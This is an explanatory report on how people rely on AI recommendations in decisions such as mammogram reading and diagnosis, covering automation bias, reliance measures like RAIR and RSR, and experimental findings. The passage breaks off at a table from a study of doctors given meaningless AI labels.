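# Protocols for aligning human judgement with AI recommendations: what experiments show about decision quality

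## What does it mean to align a person's judgement with an AI's recommendation?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges and loan officers all face versions of this. The quality of the decisions depends partly on how often the system is right and partly on what the person does with its recommendation. An *advice protocol* is a fixed procedure for when and how the person sees the recommendation, and what they must do before making the final decision. For example, a hospital might show the AI's answer straight away, or hold it back until the doctor has written down her own. The decisions may well differ even though the AI is the same.

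### One scan and one suggestion

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, assigns it a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. Beside the image, the screen shows the category an AI system suggests, which is the *advice*. Her *reliance* is what she does with that advice, whether her final category follows it or departs from it. *Trust* is her attitude to the system, and it can differ from her reliance. She may think poorly of the software and still follow it at the end of a long shift, or think highly of it and overrule it on a scan she feels sure about.

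Suppose the scan does show a cancer. If she accepts the AI's 2, she has followed wrong advice, which researchers call *overreliance*. If the AI had suggested a 5 and she had kept her own 2, she would have rejected correct advice, which is *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which the radiologists believed was a new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of scans when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists,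 from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that a suggestion can strongly influence even experienced radiologists. However, the figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't measure how accurate the radiologists would have been alone, and few hospitals would buy a system with that error rate.

Part of that pull may be *anchoring*, in which the first number or answer a person sees shifts their own estimate towards it. The broader problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, which leads to two kinds of error. Dratsch's readers made *commission* errors by acting on wrong advice. An *omission* error happens when the AI marks nothing and the radiologist misses a tumour she would have found by looking for herself. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Five radiology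 societies warn of both tendencies in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

When someone changes their judgement to match an AI's recommendation, the change alone doesn't show whether they looked at the evidence again or deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a category after seeing AI output said that sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it over their own first judgement.

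*Calibration* is a match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a calibrated AI gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be correct. The radiologist's trust is also calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is.

### Agreeing, or agreeing only when the AI is right

In this report, "alignment" means bringing a person's judgement into line with an AI's recommendation, whereas in most writing about AI it means getting a system to act in line with human intentions and values. The goal can be to make the person agree with the AI, or to make them agree with it only when it is right.

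Two radiologists can agree with an AI equally often but differ in accuracy, so measuring agreement alone would miss the difference. Suppose an AI is right on 90 scans out of 100. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion has perfect agreement and gets 90 scans right. A second radiologist corrects eight of the ten wrong suggestions but also rejects two correct ones, so she agrees with the AI on 90 scans and gets 96 right. A third accepts all ten wrong suggestions and rejects ten correct ones, so he also agrees with the AI on 90 scans but gets only 80 right.

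In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four diagnostic studies with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied a good deal between medical settings. They consider agreement an insufficient measure, partly because a doctor who already had the same answer counts as agreeing even though the AI changed nothing.

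Plain agreement can still be a sensible goal. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it makes sense to follow the AI, but if the AI is wrong in that case, the choice counts as inappropriate under the usual definition. The paper also describes two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. The lender follows it both times, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under the same definition, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nothing could have told the two cases apart.

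Fok and Weld call the usual definition *outcome-graded*. They prefer a *strategy-graded* one, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. This seems fairer to the person, who has to choose before the answer is known. The outcome-graded definition is still useful for judging a protocol over many cases, because an experimenter who has the answer key can count how often people separated good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two reasons someone may follow bad advice. They may have misjudged how reliable the AI was, or they may have judged its reliability correctly and then decided badly on the case at hand. The outcome-graded definition does not separate these errors, although they need different remedies.

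Appropriate reliance is also different from accuracy. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let anyone check perfectly whether it is right. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise work the problem out themselves. Their reliance is equally good, but Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%. Both have reached *complementarity*, meaning that person and AI together decide better than either does alone. Fok and Weld think researchers should aim for complementarity or overall performance, and perhaps drop the phrase "appropriate reliance".

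"Alignment" has other meanings in this literature. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) uses it for a relation between the AI's confidence and the person's own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish sharing a person's decision from sharing their reasons. They gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children, with replies from three AI advisors. When asked which advisor they would consult, participants most often (40% of choices) picked one that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Such dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the study could not measure accuracy, but the result suggests that people who ask for advice don't always want agreement.

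Researchers write about aligning a person's judgement with an AI's recommendation as *appropriate reliance* or *trust calibration*. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes trust calibration as the process by which a person adjusts their expectations of how reliable and trustworthy the automation is. "Alignment protocol" is not a standard term, and the nearest one for the procedures is *human-AI collaboration protocol*. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any set of rules that fixes how, and whether, people interact with an AI tool in a decision task.

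Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found even the established concepts still fragmented. Ten of the studies scored only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten also considered what people thought before they saw the advice, and the remaining two examined how far the technology dominated its users. Two papers that report on "appropriate reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

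### Origins in aviation and industry

Much of the vocabulary is older than today's AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced two terms still in use, *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for rejecting what it can do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays and automated aids did much of the navigating and fault detection. They had the pilots fly simulated scenarios with chances to make omission and commission errors, and traced both errors to the same habit of using the automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking out information.

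*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a laboratory version with 80 students. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

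The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had treated it the same way, an aid that failed on roughly one event in five would not have improved their overall score. A rise in average accuracy can therefore hide a new kind of mistake, and whether an aid is worth using depends on how often it fails.

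The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, but they still made errors by following it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, combined this work with research on trust between people. They describe cases of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. They call trust that exceeds what the system can do *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of it *distrust*.

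Lee and See also point out that calibration is not enough. A radiologist who knows that her AI is right nine times out of ten has well-calibrated trust overall, but she still doesn't know which scans it will get wrong. For that, her trust would have to vary with the AI's ability on different cases. Lee and See call this *resolution*, and many advice protocols are designed to provide it.

### The protocols and what they are for

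*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compares several ways of giving people suggestions from the same simulated AI. The experiment asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some also saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The last three are examples of *cognitive forcing*, a step meant to make a person think before accepting advice.

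Training comes before a decision, and cognitive forcing acts while the person is making it. Adaptive help goes further by changing what the person sees. Harvard SEAS's *AI recommendations* describes a system that adjusts its recommendations to each user. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chooses which written analyses to show in order to nudge people towards a particular decision, which may differ from the AI's recommendation.

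| Protocol | What the person does | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may revise | Prevent anchoring, and make the person look harder when the AI disagrees |
| Explanations | Reads the AI's reasons along with its recommendation | Let the person spot faulty reasoning and reject the advice that rests on it |
| Displayed confidence | Sees how sure the AI is of this answer | Lead the person to lean on the AI when it is likely to be right and to check when it is not |
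| Adaptive help | Gets advice or analysis that varies with the person and the case | Give help where it improves the decision and hold it back where it invites overreliance |
| Training | Learns beforehand about the AI's errors or common errors of judgement | Improve later decisions without adding a step to each one |
| Conversation to agreement | Exchanges estimates or reasons with the AI until the two agree | Pool what each side knows, so that the shared answer beats both starting points |

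Only the last of these makes agreement the stopping point. The others can succeed while the person and the AI still disagree.

Organisations already have ways of overseeing automated decisions, and a new protocol has to offer some benefit beyond them. In *human review*, the AI proposes a decision and a person approves, changes or rejects it, a step the law sometimes requires. In *double reading*, common in breast screening, two readers judge the same image independently. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that an AI can replace one of them, which differs from advising a radiologist who has yet to decide. In *selective automation*, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort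 when they saw a confident AI prediction, which is one reason to consider letting the AI decide such cases alone.

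## How is good reliance measured, and when does more agreement mean better decisions?

To find out whether an advice protocol improves reliance, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the AI. Most researchers have participants answer a question on their own, see the AI's answer, and then keep or change their own. Psychologists developed this *judge-advisor* design to study how people use advice from one another. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of it.

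Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical experiment with 348 people. In one of its three tasks, participants read a profile from US census data, with details such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also rated their confidence. Next they saw predictions from one or more AI advisers, each with a short explanation. To show they had read the explanations, they had to pick out the details each AI had highlighted. Then they predicted again. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 test profiles.

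When a doctor's final diagnosis is wrong, the AI's advice may have led them to abandon a correct one, or they may never have been able to make it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, and that only a first answer recorded before the advice reveals it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI comes in, and that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. The standard experiment, which asks people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, therefore tests one particular protocol. Its results may not carry over to systems that show the advice straight away.

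### The measures

The simplest measure is the *switch rate*, which shows how often people give up their own answer for the AI's:

switch rate = answers switched to the AI's ÷ answers that at first differed from the AI's

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

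Suppose a valuer puts a house at $400,000, the AI suggests $500,000, and the valuer settles on $475,000. The weight of advice is the $75,000 she moved divided by the $100,000 gap between her first estimate and the AI's, or 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Neither this measure nor the switch rate depends on whether the advice was good.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, covers the cases where the advice could help, and *relative self-reliance*, or RSR, covers those where it could do harm:

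RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong

Someone who relied perfectly would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do so, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot.

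*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a measure that combines the two kinds of case, *accuracy after initial disagreement*:

accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers in cases of initial disagreement ÷ all cases of initial disagreement

All of these measures except the weight of advice leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start, because we can't tell whose judgement the person relied on. This loses little for yes/no questions. With more options, a person and an AI can start with the same wrong answer and the person can still end up right, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as collaboration, not reliance. RAIR and RSR also need a question with a right answer.

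### A hundred X-rays

An invented example shows how these numbers fit together. Carla and Deniz each look at the same 100 X-rays and say whether a bone is broken. They give identical answers before seeing the AI's advice. Both the person and the AI are right on 60 X-rays, only the AI is right on 20, only the person is right on 10, and neither is right on 10. So Carla and Deniz each get 70 right alone, and the AI gets 80.

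They disagree with the AI on 30 X-rays. If they keep their answer whenever the AI shares it, the advice can only make a difference on those 30, and the number they get right in the end is:

final accuracy = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

Suppose Carla has a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.1, while Deniz has 0.8 and 0.5.

| Measure | Carla | Deniz |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI when only the AI is right (RAIR) | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
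| Holds firm when only the person is right (RSR) | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Switch rate | 27 of 30 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 19 of 30 (63%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Final agreement with the AI | 97% | 91% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 81% |

Carla agrees with the AI more often and gets fewer X-rays right. If she had followed it every time, she would have scored 80%. Someone who could perfectly sort good advice from bad would score 90% and agree with the AI on 90% of the X-rays. Anyone who agrees more often than that must have abandoned a correct answer at least once to follow the AI.

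### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Each time Carla switches to the AI's reading of an X-ray, she gains a point if the AI was right and loses one if she was right. The AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so even someone who switched at random would gain on average. Their average score would be 70 plus a tenth of a point for every percentage point of their switch rate.

Carla accepts 90% of the advice that would correct her and 90% of the advice that would mislead her, so her score is exactly what random switching would produce. She reaches 79% only because the AI is the better reader. Deniz accepts 80% of the good advice and 50% of the bad. Random switching at his overall rate of 70% would have given him 77 right answers, and his judgement about when to switch added four more.

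A person sorts advice better than chance if their RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1. To beat the AI, they must catch more of its errors than the number of its good corrections they reject. Carla catches one error and rejects two good corrections, so she scores one point below the AI. Deniz catches five errors and rejects four good corrections, so he scores one point above it.

If the AI were less accurate than the person, more agreement would lead to worse decisions unless the person could tell when the AI was right. If the numbers were swapped, so that only the AI was right on 10 X-rays and only the person was right on 20, someone who never switched to the AI's answer would get 80 right, and someone who always switched would get 70.

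Schoeffer and colleagues worked out a similar relation for yes/no decisions where people see the advice at once and give no first answer. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its recommendations, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones they follow. If they cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, their expected accuracy is 58%. The range narrows as agreement rises. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, agreement of 91% allows final accuracy between 71% and 89%, and agreement of 97% allows only 77% to 83%. High agreement with a good AI therefore prevents both large losses and large gains in accuracy. People who override too often can't beat the AI, however well they choose which recommendations to override. With an AI that is 90% accurate, this happens when they follow less than 80% of its advice.

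The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which two explanations both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow the AI less often than before and choose well. With the other, they follow it in 90% of cases and are wrong every time they override it. A researcher who measured only accuracy would rate the two explanations as equally good.

Something like this happens in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases where people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the AI more, and the researchers found no sign that this effect was stronger for right advice than for wrong advice. The gains may have come from people moving closer to an AI that was usually right, as Carla did, rather than from better judgement.

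Sometimes RAIR and RSR move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%. Whether a higher RAIR makes up for a lower RSR depends on the mix of cases. With Carla's and Deniz's X-rays, a fall of 0.2 in RSR means two fewer right answers, which a rise of 0.1 in RAIR would offset. If the AI were the weaker reader, as in the swapped numbers, offsetting the same fall in RSR would take a rise of 0.4 in RAIR.

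### Comparison with a rational user

Perfect sorting is a harsh standard, since the X-ray may contain nothing to show that the AI has misread it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* replaces it with a rational user who has the same information as the real one. This user sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right on a case like this, and chooses the likelier one. Her expected score is the *benchmark*, the best anyone could expect from choosing between the two answers. The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could add.

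The framework then splits a real person's shortfall into two parts. Researchers count how often the person sided with the AI when the two disagreed, then calculate the score the rational user would get by siding with it equally often but choosing the cases. The benchmark minus that score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely. That score minus the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. The paper expresses both losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark, but this section uses points because they are easier to follow.

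If the benchmark for the X-rays is perfect sorting, the rational user scores 90. Carla switched 27 times. The best possible 27 switches would include all 20 good ones and 7 bad ones, for a score of 83, so she loses 7 points through reliance and another 4 through discrimination. Deniz switched 21 times, and the best possible 21 switches would have scored 89, so he loses 1 point through reliance and 8 through discrimination.

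Deniz needs help to see which advice is wrong. Carla should lean on the AI less only if she can pick which switches to give up, as the calculation assumes. She can't, so her accuracy would fall if she just switched less often. Her discrimination loss is smaller than his, even though she doesn't discriminate at all, because someone who switches on nearly everything has few chances left to choose badly. The two losses measure where accuracy was lost, but they are a poor guide to how skilled a person is. According to the paper, a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

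The split explains how the same team can seem to rely on the AI both too little and too much. Many human-AI teams score below the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more. Yet when researchers count the errors, most come from following wrong advice. Carla, for example, scores one point below the AI, but nine of her eleven errors come from accepting bad advice.

The paper applies the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the US law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to overrely on the AI. In the new analysis, people did side with the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the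 AI less would not have fixed. In another, Lai and Tan had people spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by also considering the participants' answers. An experiment like that can hardly show complementarity, whatever protocol it tests. In the third, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

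The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If a hotel review is unique, for example, researchers can't count how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like it. They can either treat the known outcomes as if the rational user could have foreseen them, which sets the benchmark too high, or group similar cases together, which sets it too low. The main results use the high version, so some of the measured discrimination loss is probably due to bad luck that no user could have avoided. The paper reports that the low version supports the same conclusions.

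### What participants were never told

To identify the best decision, a rational user needs to know how the experimenter will score her answers and how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 had a right answer to judge people against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Only seven clearly scored people by the same rule they used to reward them.

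Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants lose 50 cents for booking a flight that is delayed or turning down one that is on time. The experimenters tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time and show them its "confidence", but don't say how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure means. People who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the chance that a given flight would be late. The experimenters therefore have no best decision to compare people's choices with, and no grounds for calling them biased. Like Fok and Weld, Hullman and colleagues would judge a decision by what the person could know at the time, not by how it turned out.

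Some conclusions still hold despite the critique. If people with the AI are more accurate than people without it in a randomised experiment, the AI improved their accuracy. But the researchers can't conclude that people reason badly, because the participants may have made sensible guesses about things no one told them. One objection is that people know something about flights from everyday life. Hullman and colleagues answer that the experiment then also tests whether those beliefs happen to match the researchers' dataset.

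People at work also often don't know how reliable their AI is, so an experiment that withholds this information may give a realistic picture of what they do. But the first remedy to try would then be telling them how reliable it is, before adding a step that forces them to think harder. The studies in the sample are now at least five years old, so the share of well-specified experiments may have changed.

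### AI systems that are wrong too often

Hullman and colleagues found that even when experimenters gave participants an accuracy figure, it was often misleading. The most common problem was that the figure described the AI's performance on a large test set, while the cases participants saw had a different error rate.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how such a gap arises. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right on 86% of reviews. To get enough wrong advice to study, they picked eight reviews the AI had judged correctly and eight it had judged incorrectly. They didn't directly mislead participants, because they gave no accuracy figure, but the AI's advice on these 16 reviews was no more accurate than guessing.

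Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases where the advice was right (the RAIR) and about 28% where it was wrong (an RSR of about 72%). They barely told right advice from wrong and mostly kept their first answers, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, participants switched in 39% of cases with right advice and 31% with wrong advice, so they told the two apart somewhat better.

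Experiments like this are designed this way for a good practical reason. If an AI is wrong on two cases in a hundred, a participant who judges a hundred cases will have at most two chances to resist bad advice, so RSR will be mostly noise. But the artificial mix can make a helpful protocol look harmful, or the reverse. Suppose Deniz behaves just as he did before on the swapped set of X-rays, where only the AI is right on 10 and only he is right on 20. The advice raised his score from 70 to 81 on the original set, but it would lower his score from 80 to 78 on the swapped set.

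Recalculating accuracy with a realistic mix of cases would correct for this only if people behaved the same way with a better AI, and they probably wouldn't. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to overrely on highly capable systems and underrely on weak ones. So people may be worse at resisting bad advice from a system that is almost always right than they are in the laboratory. Laboratory results are much more useful for comparing protocols under the same conditions than for predicting how many errors a hospital should expect.

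### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than tracking what they do with its advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected ratings on matters such as trust, confidence and usefulness.

These ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, explanations raised RAIR by nine percentage points but barely changed average trust, which was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

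A closer link between trust and behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because trust can accompany both good and bad reliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants answered questions about how they related to the AI, including how much they trusted it. Higher ratings correlated with both higher accuracy (0.26) and more overreliance (0.22), so a designer who raised those ratings would not know whether she was getting more accuracy or more overreliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

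### The 2026 review of measures

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen reported overreliance, ten reported RAIR, and nine reported RSR. The agreement rate, the switch rate and underreliance each appeared in eight. Five experiments reported accuracy after initial disagreement.

Researchers can calculate overreliance in several ways. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the nine times Carla wrongly gave way by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 30%. Dividing the same nine by the ten cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong gives 90%. If researchers count all 20 cases where the AI was wrong, including the ten she would have got wrong anyway, her overreliance is 95%.

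Researchers also disagree about how much reliance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible tests. Reliance may be excessive if people accept advice more often than the AI is right, if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or if they give up right answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for right advice. Carla fails only the first test, since she agrees with an 80% accurate AI in 97% of cases. But Deniz also fails it, agreeing in 91% of cases, even though he did better than the AI.

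The results are hard to combine because studies use so many different measures. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in which the factor tested improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse, and six with no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the methods that helped. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, nor did explanations that highlighted features or gave examples. The five negative results include the effects of hard tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are circumstances rather than remedies, so they don't represent five failed protocols. A simple count also gives a small effect on one measure the same weight as a large effect on another.

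Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers rather than people who make such decisions for a living, and about a third used a simulated AI. Few experiments followed the same people for long enough to see whether their reliance changed as they got to know the system.

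## How often do people follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

People both follow wrong AI advice and reject right advice, but how often they do each varies between experiments. In one experiment, radiologists lost most of their accuracy when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another, only 7% of pathology experts' assessments went from right to wrong after bad advice. The AI systems failed at different rates, and the researchers counted different things.

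### Doctors given wrong advice

The radiology figures come from the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion* also reports that the experiment's moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3% accurate with right suggestions and 24.8% accurate with wrong ones. These radiologists saw only a suggested category. Researchers have since tested large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue for a diagnosis in fluent prose.

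Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of them unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI.

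Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

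Those averages cover all six cases, although both groups had the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. That loss combines the harm done by wrong advice with the help that right advice would have given, because the comparison group had unaltered advice on the cases where the other group's advice had planted errors. The trial can't separate the two effects because it had no group working without AI. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the problem.

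The 7% figure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later when they could see an AI's estimates. The AI, a working system, was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold.

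In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, an expert whose own estimate had been on the correct side of the cutoff for deciding whether a sample is fit for testing followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI corrected an expert who had been on the wrong side. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had no time limit. Both can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross the cutoff. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert first says 45%, the AI says 22%, and the expert settles on 24%. Her error has shrunk from 15 points to 6, but her estimate is now on the wrong side of the cutoff.

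The 7% understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the AI gave wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The AI may also not have caused all of these errors, since people's estimates vary when they repeat a task and no group in the experiment estimated twice without the AI.

### Errors people would have made anyway

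In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from other people for the rest. The guidance was wrong half the time, but participants weren't told this. Those with AI guidance matched it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. Participants who matched wrong guidance may have reached the same answer without it.

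This gap could appear even if people ignored the guidance, though Pearson and colleagues take it as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. In an earlier experiment without guidance, people got 67% of such faces right. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would still match it on about 27 of 40 faces when it was right and 13 of 40 when it was wrong. Compared with that baseline, participants matched right guidance on about four more faces and wrong guidance on about five more. The baseline comes from different people, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that participants could tell good guidance from bad. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as without guidance.

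Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured shared errors directly. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen to be difficult. In some consultations an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others it ran hidden from the doctors.

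When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the AI was visible. Doctors who couldn't see the AI made the same mistake in 38.8% of consultations, so seeing the suggestion accounts for about 17 points, and that difference was not statistically significant. Overall the AI helped, with the right diagnosis among the doctor's three or fewer answers in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors working without it could not look anything up, which they would do in a real clinic.

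### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI system is wrong after using it repeatedly. Its two experiments recruited 223 self-described doctors through an online survey platform. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, each labelled "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to the drug, supposedly by an AI. After deciding whether to treat a patient, they learned at once whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients with either label had the same chance of recovery.

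| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
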